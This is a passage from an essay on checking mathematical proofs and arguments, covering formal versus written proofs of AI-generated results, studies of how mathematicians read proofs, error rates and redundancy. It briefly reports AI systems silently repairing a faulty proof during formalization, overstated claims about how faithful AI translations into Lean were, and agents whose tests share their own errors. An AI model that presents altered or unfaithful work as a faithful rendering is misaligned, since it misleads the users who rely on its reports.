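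A reader of the claim about p² − 1 can resolve the same doubt by asking for the missing lines, but mathematicians have been asking Mochizuki for the missing lines in his argument since 2012. Project LANA plans to refine the disputed points until someone can express them in Lean. To do that, someone will first have to define "tautologically equivalent" exactly.

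## Arguments whose steps all pass while the whole fails

Project LANA's members can't yet say whether one step of Mochizuki's proof is valid. If a perfect checker found every step of a formal proof valid, and the axioms were true, the conclusion would be true. A prose argument can pass the same step-by-step check and still fail, because some faults lie in how the steps fit together.

### Faults that no single step contains

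Here is a short argument that no number is greater than its square. If x is at least 1, multiplying both sides of x ≥ 1 by x gives x² ≥ x. If x is zero or negative, then x² is at least 0 and x is at most 0, so again x² ≥ x. Both steps are correct, but the conclusion is false, since the square of 1/2 is 1/4. The argument assumes, without saying so, that its two cases cover every number, but they leave out the numbers between 0 and 1. As with OpenSSL's missing length check, the error is an omission, so no individual line is wrong.

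A term can also change meaning between distant sections. Two chapters of an economic report might each make sense alone, even though chapter 2 defines a small firm as one with fewer than 50 employees and chapter 9 relies on a study of small firms that set the limit at 10.

Small errors can add up too. Suppose a historian compares prices in 1700 and 2000 by linking 30 estimates of how much prices changed, one for each decade, and each estimate is accurate to within 2%. Few readers would object to any of them. But if all 30 are 2% too high, the final figure is 81% too high. If each is instead equally likely to be 2% too high or 2% too low, independently of the others, the errors partly cancel, and the final error is typically about 11%.

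Mathematicians write o(N) for an amount that becomes negligible compared with N as N grows. The square root of N is one example. When N is 10,000, its square root is 100, or 1% of N. An argument can safely ignore one error of that size, but 100 of them add up to N. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined reviews of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. One result has several nested layers of o(N) terms, and a reviewer stressed that its parameters must respect a particular hierarchy. The reviewers found no substantive error in it.

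An author can also announce a different conclusion from the one they proved. For example, a trial's report might show, with every step right, that a drug lowers cholesterol, while the press release says that the drug prevents heart attacks.

### A station that pays for itself

The following argument concludes that a new railway station would cover its costs:

1. The town has 12,000 households, and three quarters of them are within two miles of the proposed site. So 9,000 households are within two miles.
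2. Two miles is a short trip by bicycle or car. So 9,000 households live near the station.
3. The station would cost £1.5 million a year to run, and a household that uses the train regularly spends about £1,000 a year on fares. So the station needs 1,500 regular households.
4. The trains would run as often as they do in neighbouring towns, where the households are similar. So households here would use the train about as much as households there.
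5. A survey in those towns found that a third of households within a ten-minute walk of a station use the train regularly. So about a third of the households near the new station would too.
6. A third of 9,000 is 3,000, which is more than 1,500. So the station would cover its costs.

Each step is reasonable by itself. Calling two miles "near" is fair for people with bicycles or cars, and calling a ten-minute walk "near" is fair in a survey about walking distance. The arithmetic in step 6 is correct given the two claims it cites, that 9,000 households live near the station and that a third of the households near it would use the train.

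The fault appears when we read steps 2 and 5 together. A ten-minute walk is about half a mile, not two miles. If 1,800 households live that close, the survey supports an estimate of only 600 regular users. The station could still pay for itself if one in eight of the other 7,200 households used it regularly, but the argument contains no evidence about them.

A reader checking step 6 could catch this by looking up what "near" meant in each place. This is easy in a six-step argument, but in a long report the two definitions might be 200 pages apart, and the reader would need a reason to suspect that word.

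Comparing every step with every other step would also work. Six steps make 15 pairs, but 1,000 steps make 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500. At one minute per pair, comparing them all would take 8,325 hours, or about four years of 40-hour weeks.

Sampling is even worse at catching a conflict between two steps than at catching a single bad step. A reader who checks 20 random steps out of 1,000 has a 2% chance of finding a lone bad step, but only about a 1 in 2,600 chance of picking both steps in a conflicting pair. For a 95% chance of picking both, the reader has to check 975 steps, and must still notice the conflict.

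Some faults in an argument don't show up in any pair of steps. For example, a budget of £100 covers any two of three £40 purchases but not all three. Checking every set of three steps in a 1,000-step argument would mean checking 166,167,000 sets.

### The Connes rigidity conjecture

Formalization prevents many of these faults. A proof checker won't accept a proof by cases without a proof that the cases cover everything, and it applies the same definition of a symbol throughout. But it doesn't compare the final theorem with the author's announcement. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish the theorem in the Lean code from the theorem in the paper, and both from the achievement the paper's authors advertise.

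One of OpenAI's ten results is a counterexample to the Connes rigidity conjecture, which concerns groups. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. From a group, mathematicians can build a larger object called its group von Neumann algebra, and different groups sometimes produce the same algebra. The conjecture, as Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W∗-superrigidity*, states it, is that a countable group with two particular properties never shares its algebra with a different countable group:

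- **Infinite conjugacy classes (ICC):** every operation except "do nothing" has infinitely many conjugates, which are versions of it that one gets by undoing some other operation, applying it, and redoing the other operation.
- **Property (T):** roughly, if the group acts on a space by rotations and barely moves some vector, then it leaves some nonzero vector exactly where it is.

A counterexample therefore needs two different groups with the same algebra, and at least one of them must have both properties. In OpenAI's basic pair, one group has an operation that takes exactly four repetitions to return to the start, and the other has none, so the groups are different. If the Lean code used an unusual definition of property (T), its theorem could be correct without refuting the conjecture.

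In September 2026 J. L. Nielsen argued that OpenAI's disproof was invalid and that the conjecture remains open. According to the abstract of Nielsen's paper, which theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on the social network Mathstodon, Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code, found two independent ways it fails, and then formalized both objections in Lean.

Lean accepted both OpenAI's theorem and Nielsen's, so if Lean is consistent, the two can't contradict each other, and at least one of the written accounts must misdescribe what its code proves. To find out which one, someone has to compare the definitions in the code with the standard ones, because running Lean again wouldn't show it.

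Nielsen is wrong about the conjecture itself, because other people have also found counterexamples. Zhou constructed a different pair of groups with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol and had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement on 1 August. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website, gives a third construction.

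These papers don't settle whether Nielsen is right about OpenAI's own groups. OpenAI claimed an infinite family of different groups that all share one algebra, which a single pair can't confirm. As MathWorld notes, such a family also answers Sorin Popa's later question about whether only finitely many groups can share an algebra. But Zhou describes OpenAI's groups as having both required properties, and the one review of this result that Sienicki and Sienicki examined found the construction sound. The evidence favours OpenAI, though one review is weak support in a dispute over definitions.

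### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean version

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that they can "blow up", meaning that the speed they predict becomes infinite at some point. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". That is true of the theorem, but the certification doesn't give the same assurance about the written proof.

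In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared OpenAI's paper with the Lean code and found that some intermediate results differ. Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper concerns the solution of an equation containing a known function F. It limits the size of the solution's first m derivatives, which measure how quickly the solution changes, how quickly that rate changes, and so on. This limit uses the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest result in Lean uses the first m + 5 and is therefore weaker.

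The paper's stronger version is probably right as well. Both functions are sums of waves, one for each point k on a two-dimensional grid. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, its wave at k has a size of at most about 1/|k|^(m+4), where |k| is the distance of k from the centre. Solving the equation can multiply this by |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|^m. That leaves

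|k|^m × |k| / |k|^(m+4) = 1/|k|³.

On a two-dimensional grid, such a sum is finite whenever the power is greater than 2, so 3 is enough. The Lean proof uses a power of 4, which requires one more derivative of F.

The second, bigger mismatch is in a bound on a quantity involving the pressure, which OpenAI uses to show that two solutions must be the same. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two flows, while the Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place. Neither bound follows easily from the other. The proofs also differ, because the Lean proof avoids a theorem that the paper cites.

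Neither mismatch casts doubt on the blow-up theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean proof establishes it, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The mismatches matter more to a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in new work, since Lean hasn't checked the paper's version of the lemma.

Lean can accept the formal version of an informal proof that is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues show an exchange in which a user gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When the user asked for the same argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Any AI system that revises its code until Lean accepts it can make repairs like this.

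The formal statement can also hide a case nobody considered. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest non-negative integer for which x + y = n has no solution in non-negative integers. No such n exists, since x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of non-negative integers returns 0 if the set is empty, so Lean can accept a theorem about n by setting n to 0 without warning.

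Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can detect every undefined number of this kind. The result covers an infinite list of equations, some extremely hard, so it doesn't rule out a careful reader checking the definitions in one paper.

Bad translations can be common. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements in one book. Lean had accepted the code, but Jack McCarthy, who examined it, put the accurate share at 0%. That is one person's assessment of one book.

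A formal theorem can also be accurate but cover only part of an announcement. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. OpenAI's six papers also claim that infinitely many exist, which that proof doesn't establish.

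### What a checker needs besides the steps

A list of definitions would have exposed the fault in the station argument. If "near" has one official meaning, a checker can compare each use with it, and step 5 fails at once. For a term that appears in 40 steps, this takes 40 comparisons, while comparing every pair of uses takes 780. Other faults call for other information:

| Possible fault | What the checker needs |
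|---|---|
| A missing case | A list of the cases and a reason why there are no others |
| Errors that add up | The largest total error the conclusion can tolerate, and each step's share of it |
| A conclusion that differs from the announcement | The exact wording of the announcement |

For example, if the historian's conclusion holds only when the final price estimate is at most 10% too high, each of the 30 links can be only about 0.3% too high. A checker who knows this would reject a 2% error that otherwise looks harmless.

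When an argument has both a written and a formal version, the checker also needs to know which parts correspond. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a table that matches its theorems to the Lean code, with text explaining the differences. For instance, one formal definition requires a graph to have degree at least 7, while the paper requires only 5. This difference is harmless because every random graph in the paper has degree above 7.

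The checker should also work from the original document. Sienicki and Sienicki took part in an early audit of another of OpenAI's ten results, in which the auditors objected to what appeared to be a formula for the probability of success. The formula in the paper was for the probability of failure, marked by a bar over a symbol, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the auditors withdrew it when they saw the original.

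This might not have exposed the error in Kempe's proof, where the first colour swap could spoil the second. A checker would also have needed a note of what each swap relied on and what it changed.

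## How mathematicians check proofs they cannot verify line by line

Published proofs rarely list their definitions, cases and permitted errors, and their readers make mistakes. One bad step can ruin a proof, and the chance of judging every step correctly falls quickly as a proof gets longer. Yet mathematicians rely on one another's theorems for decades, and few of the heavily used ones turn out to be false.

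Avigad, who poses this puzzle, answers that a proof is more than a series of steps that a reader must follow without error. Mathematicians build proofs to survive small faults, much as engineers build bridges. He also compares a proof to a novel. Someone who has read *Pride and Prejudice* can reliably describe the characters' motives but not how many times the letter p occurs, and Avigad thinks judging a proof is more like describing the motives.

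### Avigad's three strategies

Avigad thinks mathematicians keep proofs reliable by reducing the information a reader has to check, making errors easy to detect, and providing more than one route to a result. He lists eight practices that help: reasoning by analogy, breaking proofs into modules, generalizing, using algebraic abstraction, collecting examples, classifying, developing complementary approaches and visualizing. Most of them serve more than one of the three aims.

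A reader has less to check when a proof resembles one they already know. For example, whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, apart from the order and trivial factors such as −1. The same is true of the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. A reader who knows the proof for whole numbers can concentrate on the places where the proof for Gaussian integers might differ.

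The usual proof that whole numbers factor uniquely into primes relies mainly on division with remainder, where the remainder has to be smaller than the divisor. For Gaussian integers, which have the form a + bi with a and b whole numbers, we can divide exactly and then round both parts of the answer to the nearest whole number. Each part moves by at most 1/2, so the answer moves by at most √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 0.71. This is less than 1, so the remainder is smaller than the divisor and the proof still works. For numbers of the form a + b√−5, the same rounding can move the answer by √(1/4 + 5/4), or about 1.22, so the proof no longer works. Unique factorization fails there too, since 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

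A modular proof consists of lemmas that readers can check separately. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes needs the lemma that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor. Multiplying together the primes in any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that, by the lemma, has a prime factor. That factor can't be on the list, because dividing the number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1.

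To follow an argument that uses a lemma, a reader needs to know what the lemma states but not how to prove it. If the lemma is true but its proof is wrong, someone can replace the proof without changing anything else. A false lemma does more damage. When Voevodsky found one in his own work, he had to check that a weaker version was enough for everything that had relied on the original.

Redundancy can conflict with the aim of reducing information, because a second route gives the reader more to read. Avigad thinks redundancy is often worth the extra reading. Mathematicians have published more than 200 proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders that square numbers can leave.

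### Why a general lemma exposes errors

Avigad once heard the mathematician Jon Borwein describe a computer calculation of a complicated sum. Every term was zero or more, but the computer's answer was negative. Borwein thought it was good that the error was so obvious, because people tend to accept wrong answers that look right.

Authors can make their errors easier to spot by stating lemmas as generally as possible. Suppose a long proof has made a dozen assumptions about a number n, and the author writes, "Since 12 divides n², 12 divides n." To test this step on an example, a reader has to find a number that satisfies all the assumptions, which may be difficult. The author could instead state the lemma that, for all positive whole numbers d and n, if d divides n², then d divides n. The reader can test this lemma with any positive whole numbers. With d = 12 and n = 6, d divides 36 but not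 6, so the lemma is false.

Counterexamples to the general version are also common. The square of n is a multiple of 12 exactly when n is a multiple of 6. The lemma fails for every odd multiple of 6, so someone who tries random multiples of 6 will find a counterexample half the time. Under the original dozen assumptions, the only counterexample might be a number too large for anyone to try.

A typical lemma has the form "everything that satisfies A also satisfies B". Weakening A extends the lemma to more things, and strengthening B adds to what must be true of each, so either change makes the lemma more likely to be false. Avigad points out that mathematicians nevertheless tend to claim as much as possible, which challenges readers to find a counterexample.

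A false generalization doesn't necessarily invalidate the proof. If one of the dozen assumptions was that n is a multiple of 4, the original step is correct, because n must also be a multiple of 3. The author can then add the missing condition to the lemma.

This kind of testing works only if readers try the right examples. The rule (ab)² = a²b² holds for ordinary numbers but can fail in a group, where a and b are operations and ab means doing one after the other. Suppose a and b are flips of an equilateral triangle about two different axes. Doing either flip twice puts the triangle back, so a²b² changes nothing. But one flip followed by the other turns the triangle by a third of a circle, so (ab)² turns it by two thirds. Avigad notes that a competent reader would spot this sort of error right away, having learned to classify groups by whether the order of operations matters.

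Mathematicians publish collections of awkward cases, such as *Counterexamples in Topology*. The people who reused Baker's proof apparently didn't think of the right case.

A reader with only an hour might do better to test a proof's lemmas on awkward examples than to check random lines. However, no example would have exposed the gap in Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because the claim he hadn't proved was true.

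### Ideas and formal details

Avigad offers these strategies in defence of the standard view that an informal proof is correct if and only if it has a formal counterpart. In *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, Larvor praises the strategies but denies that they favour this view. He argues that they help keep an informal argument sound but have nothing to do with formalising it, so a critic of the standard view such as Rav could accept them all.

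Larvor seems right about this. Avigad can reply that the strategies help people produce sound arguments, and that logicians have shown that sound arguments can be formalized. Larvor accepts this indirect connection, but so can a critic of the standard view.

Larvor also remarks that most of the strategies would be good advice for lawyers and historians, so the strategies alone can't explain why mathematics is so reliable. Part of the explanation may be that counterexamples are more decisive in mathematics. The number 6 refutes the lemma about d and n, but a famine without a revolt doesn't refute a historian's claim that famines cause revolts, because the historian probably meant that they usually do.

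Thurston argues in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that people aren't very good at checking whether a proof is formally correct but are quite good at sensing where it might be weak. In his view, mathematics is reliable mainly because mathematicians think critically about ideas. Specialists can often explain a new proof to each other in minutes, though the same proof takes an hour to present in a talk and 15 or 20 pages to write down. When Thurston read a paper in a field he knew, he looked for the idea behind each passage, and he often felt it would be easier to write out the details himself than to follow them in the paper.

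One of Thurston's examples is Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts judged basically correct from its main ideas long before anyone could check the details. The journal received Thurston's essay in October 1993, two months after Katz had found a gap in the proof that experts hadn't detected from those ideas.

Thurston was describing his own experience, and other mathematicians describe theirs differently. *As Thurston Says* criticises philosophers and education researchers for treating his essay as evidence about mathematicians in general, since mathematicians' opinions about their work are diverse and unstable. Researchers can check what mathematicians report by watching them read.

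### Watching mathematicians read

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight research mathematicians to think aloud while they judged short arguments in number theory, which wasn't the main field of any of them. The first four were student attempts to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. The rest were harder, and Weber presented them as submissions to a journal. Altogether, the mathematicians encountered 225 claims that they could reasonably judge:

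| Response | Claims |
|---|---|
| Accepted at once, without comment | 122 |
| Accepted after reasoning about the properties of the numbers | 48 |
| Accepted after only trying examples | 19 |
| Accepted for some other reason | 10 |
| Rejected | 20 |
| Could not decide | 6 |

Only 15 of the 48 pieces of reasoning the eight mathematicians used to check the arguments amounted to a proof. One mathematician wondered whether 3^a + 1 always leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8, if a is even. He tried a = 2, got 10, and checked no other case. The claim is true, but one example doesn't prove it. Four of the eight couldn't tell whether a step was justified in one of the harder arguments, a correct proof that had appeared in the *American Mathematical Monthly*.

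Four of the mathematicians also said they would be more inclined to assume that a strange claim was wrong if a student had written it. In unfamiliar fields, one mathematician checked every step because he didn't trust his intuition, while another said he would probably just believe a published proof. In a survey described by Dreher and Heinze (2018), participants said they often accept a theorem if its proof appeared long ago and nobody has contradicted it, though full professors relied on this less than junior researchers did.

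Weber's participants spent at most 20 minutes on an argument, while a referee may spend weeks. The study therefore shows how mathematicians read proofs quickly, but it doesn't show how thoroughly they can check one given more time.

Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students as they judged six short proofs. The students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, and the mathematicians 45%. The mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof, and the students about 53 times. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines, especially where the second line needed a reason the author hadn't stated.

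One of the six proofs relied on the false claim that every number leaving a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also does. The number 9 is a counterexample, since its only prime factor is 3. All the mathematicians whose verdicts the researchers analysed rejected this proof, but only 55% of the students did. The mathematicians agreed less about arguments without a clear mistake. They split evenly on one, and five of the 12 rejected another that earlier researchers had considered a valid proof.

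Agreement can be much higher. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that it was over 98% for the typical proofs in Weber and Czocher's study, but only 62% of the mathematicians accepted the computer-assisted proof and 39% accepted the visual one.

### Do experts skim first?

Several of Weber's participants said they look over a whole proof to understand its structure before checking its lines. In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2011) call this "zooming out" and call filling the gaps between lines "zooming in". They later surveyed 118 mathematicians at top US departments for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2014). Inglis and Alcock report that 92% agreed it was not uncommon for them to skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line.

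The eye movements didn't match the idea that mathematicians scan a proof before reading it closely. On average, mathematicians first looked at the last line of a proof halfway through their reading time, and students two thirds of the way through. One mathematician said afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, but she hadn't done so.

Weber and Mejía-Ramos replied in 2013 that the proofs were too short to show how experts normally read. They also reanalysed the eye movements in finer detail and concluded that the mathematicians had skimmed. Inglis and Alcock answered in *Skimming* that this analysis depended on an invalid assumption, but agreed that the proofs were much shorter than those in research papers.

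In *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, Inglis and Alcock (2018) asked ten mathematicians to read research papers of their choice, between 4 and 53 pages long. None of the ten skimmed, which the study defined as reaching the last third of the paper during the first third of the reading time.

This is good evidence against a quick initial skim, but the participants had to read the pages in order, which may have discouraged jumping ahead. They were also reading to summarise the paper rather than to check it. That may not matter much, since *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found negligible differences between the two kinds of reading. Inglis and Alcock suggest another explanation, which is that mathematicians may use "skim" for a first reading that lasts an hour.

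If experts mostly compare neighbouring lines, they should be better at noticing a missing reason than a conflict between distant sections. This could be a serious weakness for long proofs, but none of these studies tested for it.

### How often are published proofs wrong?

Estimates of how often mathematical papers contain errors vary widely. According to *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, thought that most new results were true but that perhaps half of their proofs were wrong. An acquaintance of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport guessed that about a third of papers contain errors, and another mathematician thought 1% or fewer are seriously flawed. These are impressions, and the people who gave them may have meant different things by "error".

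Published corrections are a firmer source, but they show only the errors that someone noticed and a journal agreed to correct. Greiffenhagen, who conducted 95 interviews with editors of mathematics journals, notes that mathematicians know the literature contains many mistakes. Suppose journals correct 0.5% of papers. If one flawed paper in ten gets a correction, 5% of all papers are flawed, but if only one in a hundred does, 50% are. The 100 corrected papers that Barkallah and colleagues collected can't be used to estimate the share of flawed papers either, because the collection leaves out papers without corrections.

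Formalization is much more thorough. Avigad reports that it sometimes uncovers minor errors and omissions in published proofs. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* mentions a more significant error involving the Bloom filter, a compact way for a computer to record which items it has seen. The usual formula for how often the filter wrongly reports having seen an item was incorrect, and mathematicians argued about it for 30 years, correcting even the corrections. A formal treatment in Coq, a proof-checking language, addressed the problem.

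People tend to formalize proofs of famous theorems, which many experts have already read, so finding few fatal flaws in them would tell us little about ordinary papers. People may also repair a proof while formalizing it and leave no record of the error.

AI can now check ordinary papers cheaply. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used it on a few dozen published papers in areas of personal interest. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. Some of the stated theorems had counterexamples. One of the five was a 2023 paper that Castillo-Ramirez co-wrote. Its proof of Theorem 17 misdescribed certain functions, though the theorem still seems to be true. The co-author had noticed the mistake a few months earlier.

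Castillo-Ramirez emphasises that the AI's flags are quick to check. If the AI flags a lemma as false for n = 2 and shows why, a mathematician can confirm this in minutes, whereas checking the entire paper might take weeks. Five correct flags out of five is encouraging, but it is a small sample. A checker whose flags were right only 55% of the time would get five out of five about once in 20 attempts.

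We also don't know how many errors the AI missed. Assuming there were 40 papers, about ten were flawed if the AI catches half of the flawed ones, and about 20 if it catches a quarter. The papers weren't a random sample, and Castillo-Ramirez already had doubts about the calculation in the 2023 paper.

Existing records of errors cannot be used to measure the error rate, because they omit errors that nobody has found. Researchers could estimate the rate by choosing 100 papers at random, having AI formalize them, and recording every repair. If eight papers needed a major repair, the rate for similar papers would probably be between about 4% and 15%. The hardest parts would be deciding which repairs were major and accounting for papers that the AI failed to formalize.

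Even if many proofs were faulty, it wouldn't follow that many theorems were false. Almost all of Hilbert's theorems survived the correction of his papers. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* contrasts this with psychology and sociology, where bad methods usually lead to bad results, and suggests that mathematicians have a good sense of which claims are true. They may develop this sense partly by trying examples and noticing analogies before they write a proof.

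This reassures people who only want to use the theorem more than those who want to adapt its proof, as Baker's readers did. It also gives little reason to trust a flawed argument in a field where people's intuitions are worse.

Sometimes one proof of a theorem is wrong, but another proof still establishes the result. Isaac Newton gave two arguments for the same answer to a probability problem. He reached the answer correctly by listing the possibilities, but his more abstract argument was completely wrong, and readers were still missing the error more than 250 years later.

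## Redundancy and cross-checks

Newton's answer survived because he also had a sound argument for it. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought philosophers should build their case this way on purpose. In an 1868 passage quoted in Haack's *From the Chain to the Cable*, he says their reasoning should form a cable rather than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. The cable's "fibers may be ever so slender", as long as they are numerous and closely connected.

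### Chains, cables and shared causes

Wimsatt (1981) points out in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* that a chain of reasoning is usually weaker than its weakest step, because the other steps can fail too.

Suppose an author has three separate routes to a conclusion, and each fails a quarter of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64, or about 1.6%. Three mediocre arguments support the conclusion better than a single argument that fails 5% of the time. Since one sound route is enough, a reader can also pick the shortest, check every step and ignore the other two.

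Wimsatt calls a result robust if several independent methods lead to it. To test for robustness, an investigator compares different methods, works out what they agree on and under what conditions, and explains any disagreements. For example, a historian might date a church fire from a letter, a tax record and the tree rings in the timber used for repairs. If the letter writer copied the date from the tax record, the historian has only two independent sources, and counting all three as independent would be what Wimsatt calls illusory robustness. The later papers that adapted Baker's proof weren't independent either, since they all relied on the same faulty step.

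A shared cause of failure quickly removes most of the benefit. Suppose that 10% of the time, a shared mistake ruins all three routes at once. Each route still fails a quarter of the time overall, so without the shared mistake it must fail one time in six, because 0.10 + 0.90 × 1/6 = 0.25. The chance that all three fail is now

0.10 + 0.90 × (1/6)³ ≈ 0.104,

which is more than six times the original 1/64. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, with each route always failing a quarter of the time:

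| Chance of a shared mistake | Three routes all fail | Ten routes all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 10.0% |

However many arguments an author gives for a conclusion, the chance that they all fail is at least as high as the chance that they share a mistake. Readers rarely know that chance, and philosophers disagree about what makes evidence diverse. Schupbach argues that the usual formal definitions are unsatisfactory and proposes one based on explanation.

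### What different checks can catch

A cross-check tests a result without going through the argument for it. The easiest one is often to try a special case. Suppose an author claims that the first n square numbers add up to n(3n − 1)/2. The formula correctly gives 1 for n = 1 and 5 for n = 2. But for n = 3 it gives 12, while 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, so the formula is wrong. Passing a special case, as this formula did twice, rules out only some of the possible errors.

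Readers can also test a method on a case where they already know the answer. The argument for the new railway station assumed that a third of households within two miles would use the train regularly. The same method would probably have predicted far more passengers for a neighbouring town's existing station than it actually had. A reader could have discovered this without noticing that "near" had changed its meaning.

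Checking units catches some wrong formulas. Without air resistance, a stone takes √(2h/g) seconds to fall from a height h, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Forgetting the square root gives an answer in seconds squared, which isn't a time, so the check catches the mistake. It misses a forgotten 2, which makes the answer 29% too low but leaves it in seconds.

A rough sense of size helps readers catch other mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point. If a report says that 12,000 households spend £900 million a year on train fares, that comes to £75,000 per household, which is absurd. But nobody would notice an error of 20% this way.

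A second proof, the kind of redundancy Avigad recommends, protects a conclusion from any flaw the two proofs don't share. It doesn't show whether the first proof has a flaw, and both proofs may start from the same misunderstanding. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes the problem of shared misunderstanding in software written by AI agents. If an agent misreads what a program should do, it may write tests with the same mistake, and the program will then pass them.

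Double-entry bookkeeping has a built-in cross-check. A clerk enters every transaction twice, as a debit in one account and a credit in another, so total debits should equal total credits. If the clerk enters a £540 transaction as £540 on one side and £450 on the other, the totals differ by £90. But the totals still agree if the clerk writes £450 on both sides, picks the wrong account or forgets the transaction.

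### Casting out nines

Casting out nines is an old way to check arithmetic. The checker adds up a number's digits, then the digits of the result, and so on until one digit is left, counting 9 as 0. That digit is the remainder when the original number is divided by 9, because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on all leave a remainder of 1.

Take the multiplication 347 × 268 = 92,996:

- 3 + 4 + 7 = 14, and 1 + 4 = 5.
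- 2 + 6 + 8 = 16, and 1 + 6 = 7.
- 5 × 7 = 35, and 3 + 5 = 8.
- 9 + 2 + 9 + 9 + 6 = 35, and 3 + 5 = 8.

The last two lines match, so the answer passes. If someone had written 92,896 instead, its digits would have reduced to 7 and exposed the mistake.

When someone replaces one digit with a random different one, the check misses the error only if a 0 changes to a 9 or a 9 to a 0. That is 2 of the 90 possible changes, so the check catches about 98% of these errors. It catches a completely random wrong answer about eight times in nine. But it never catches two swapped digits, because the order of the digits doesn't affect their sum. For example, 92,969 passes just as 92,996 does.

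Casting out nines also fails to distinguish the bookkeeper's £540 from £450, but double entry reveals the difference. Two checks that miss different errors can therefore work much better than the same check done twice.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The hope is that programmers who work separately will make independent mistakes. Knight and Leveson reported a test of this hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

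Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone and produced 27 versions, each of which had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of another version they had good reason to trust.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If each program had failed independently at its own rate, this would have happened only about 126 times. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

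Some of the programmers had made the same mistake. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can compute the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Students at both universities made mistakes that led to shared failures, so a common teacher can't explain them all.

Programs can fail together even if their authors make different mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) traces this explanation to a model by Eckhardt and Lee. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs,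 but they both fail on about 0.25%, a hundred times as many.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They objected that the program was small, the programmers were students, the testing was insufficient and nobody had imposed a rigorous development method. They believed better methods would have removed most of the faults.

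In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that, where figures existed, their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments. They found no sign that the critics had tested whether their own programs failed independently. A NASA team that included one of the critics did run such a test, on 20 versions of a different program, and also found that failures were not independent.

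I think the reply succeeds, but it doesn't show that redundancy is useless. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, single versions failed on an average of about 700 inputs per million, and groups of three failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about one. The critics may also have been partly right about methods. Almeida and colleagues cite later work by Cai and others in which better training, stable specifications and cleaner procedures greatly reduced shared failures.

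A reader can't test an essay on a million random inputs to see whether its arguments fail independently. Even for software, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

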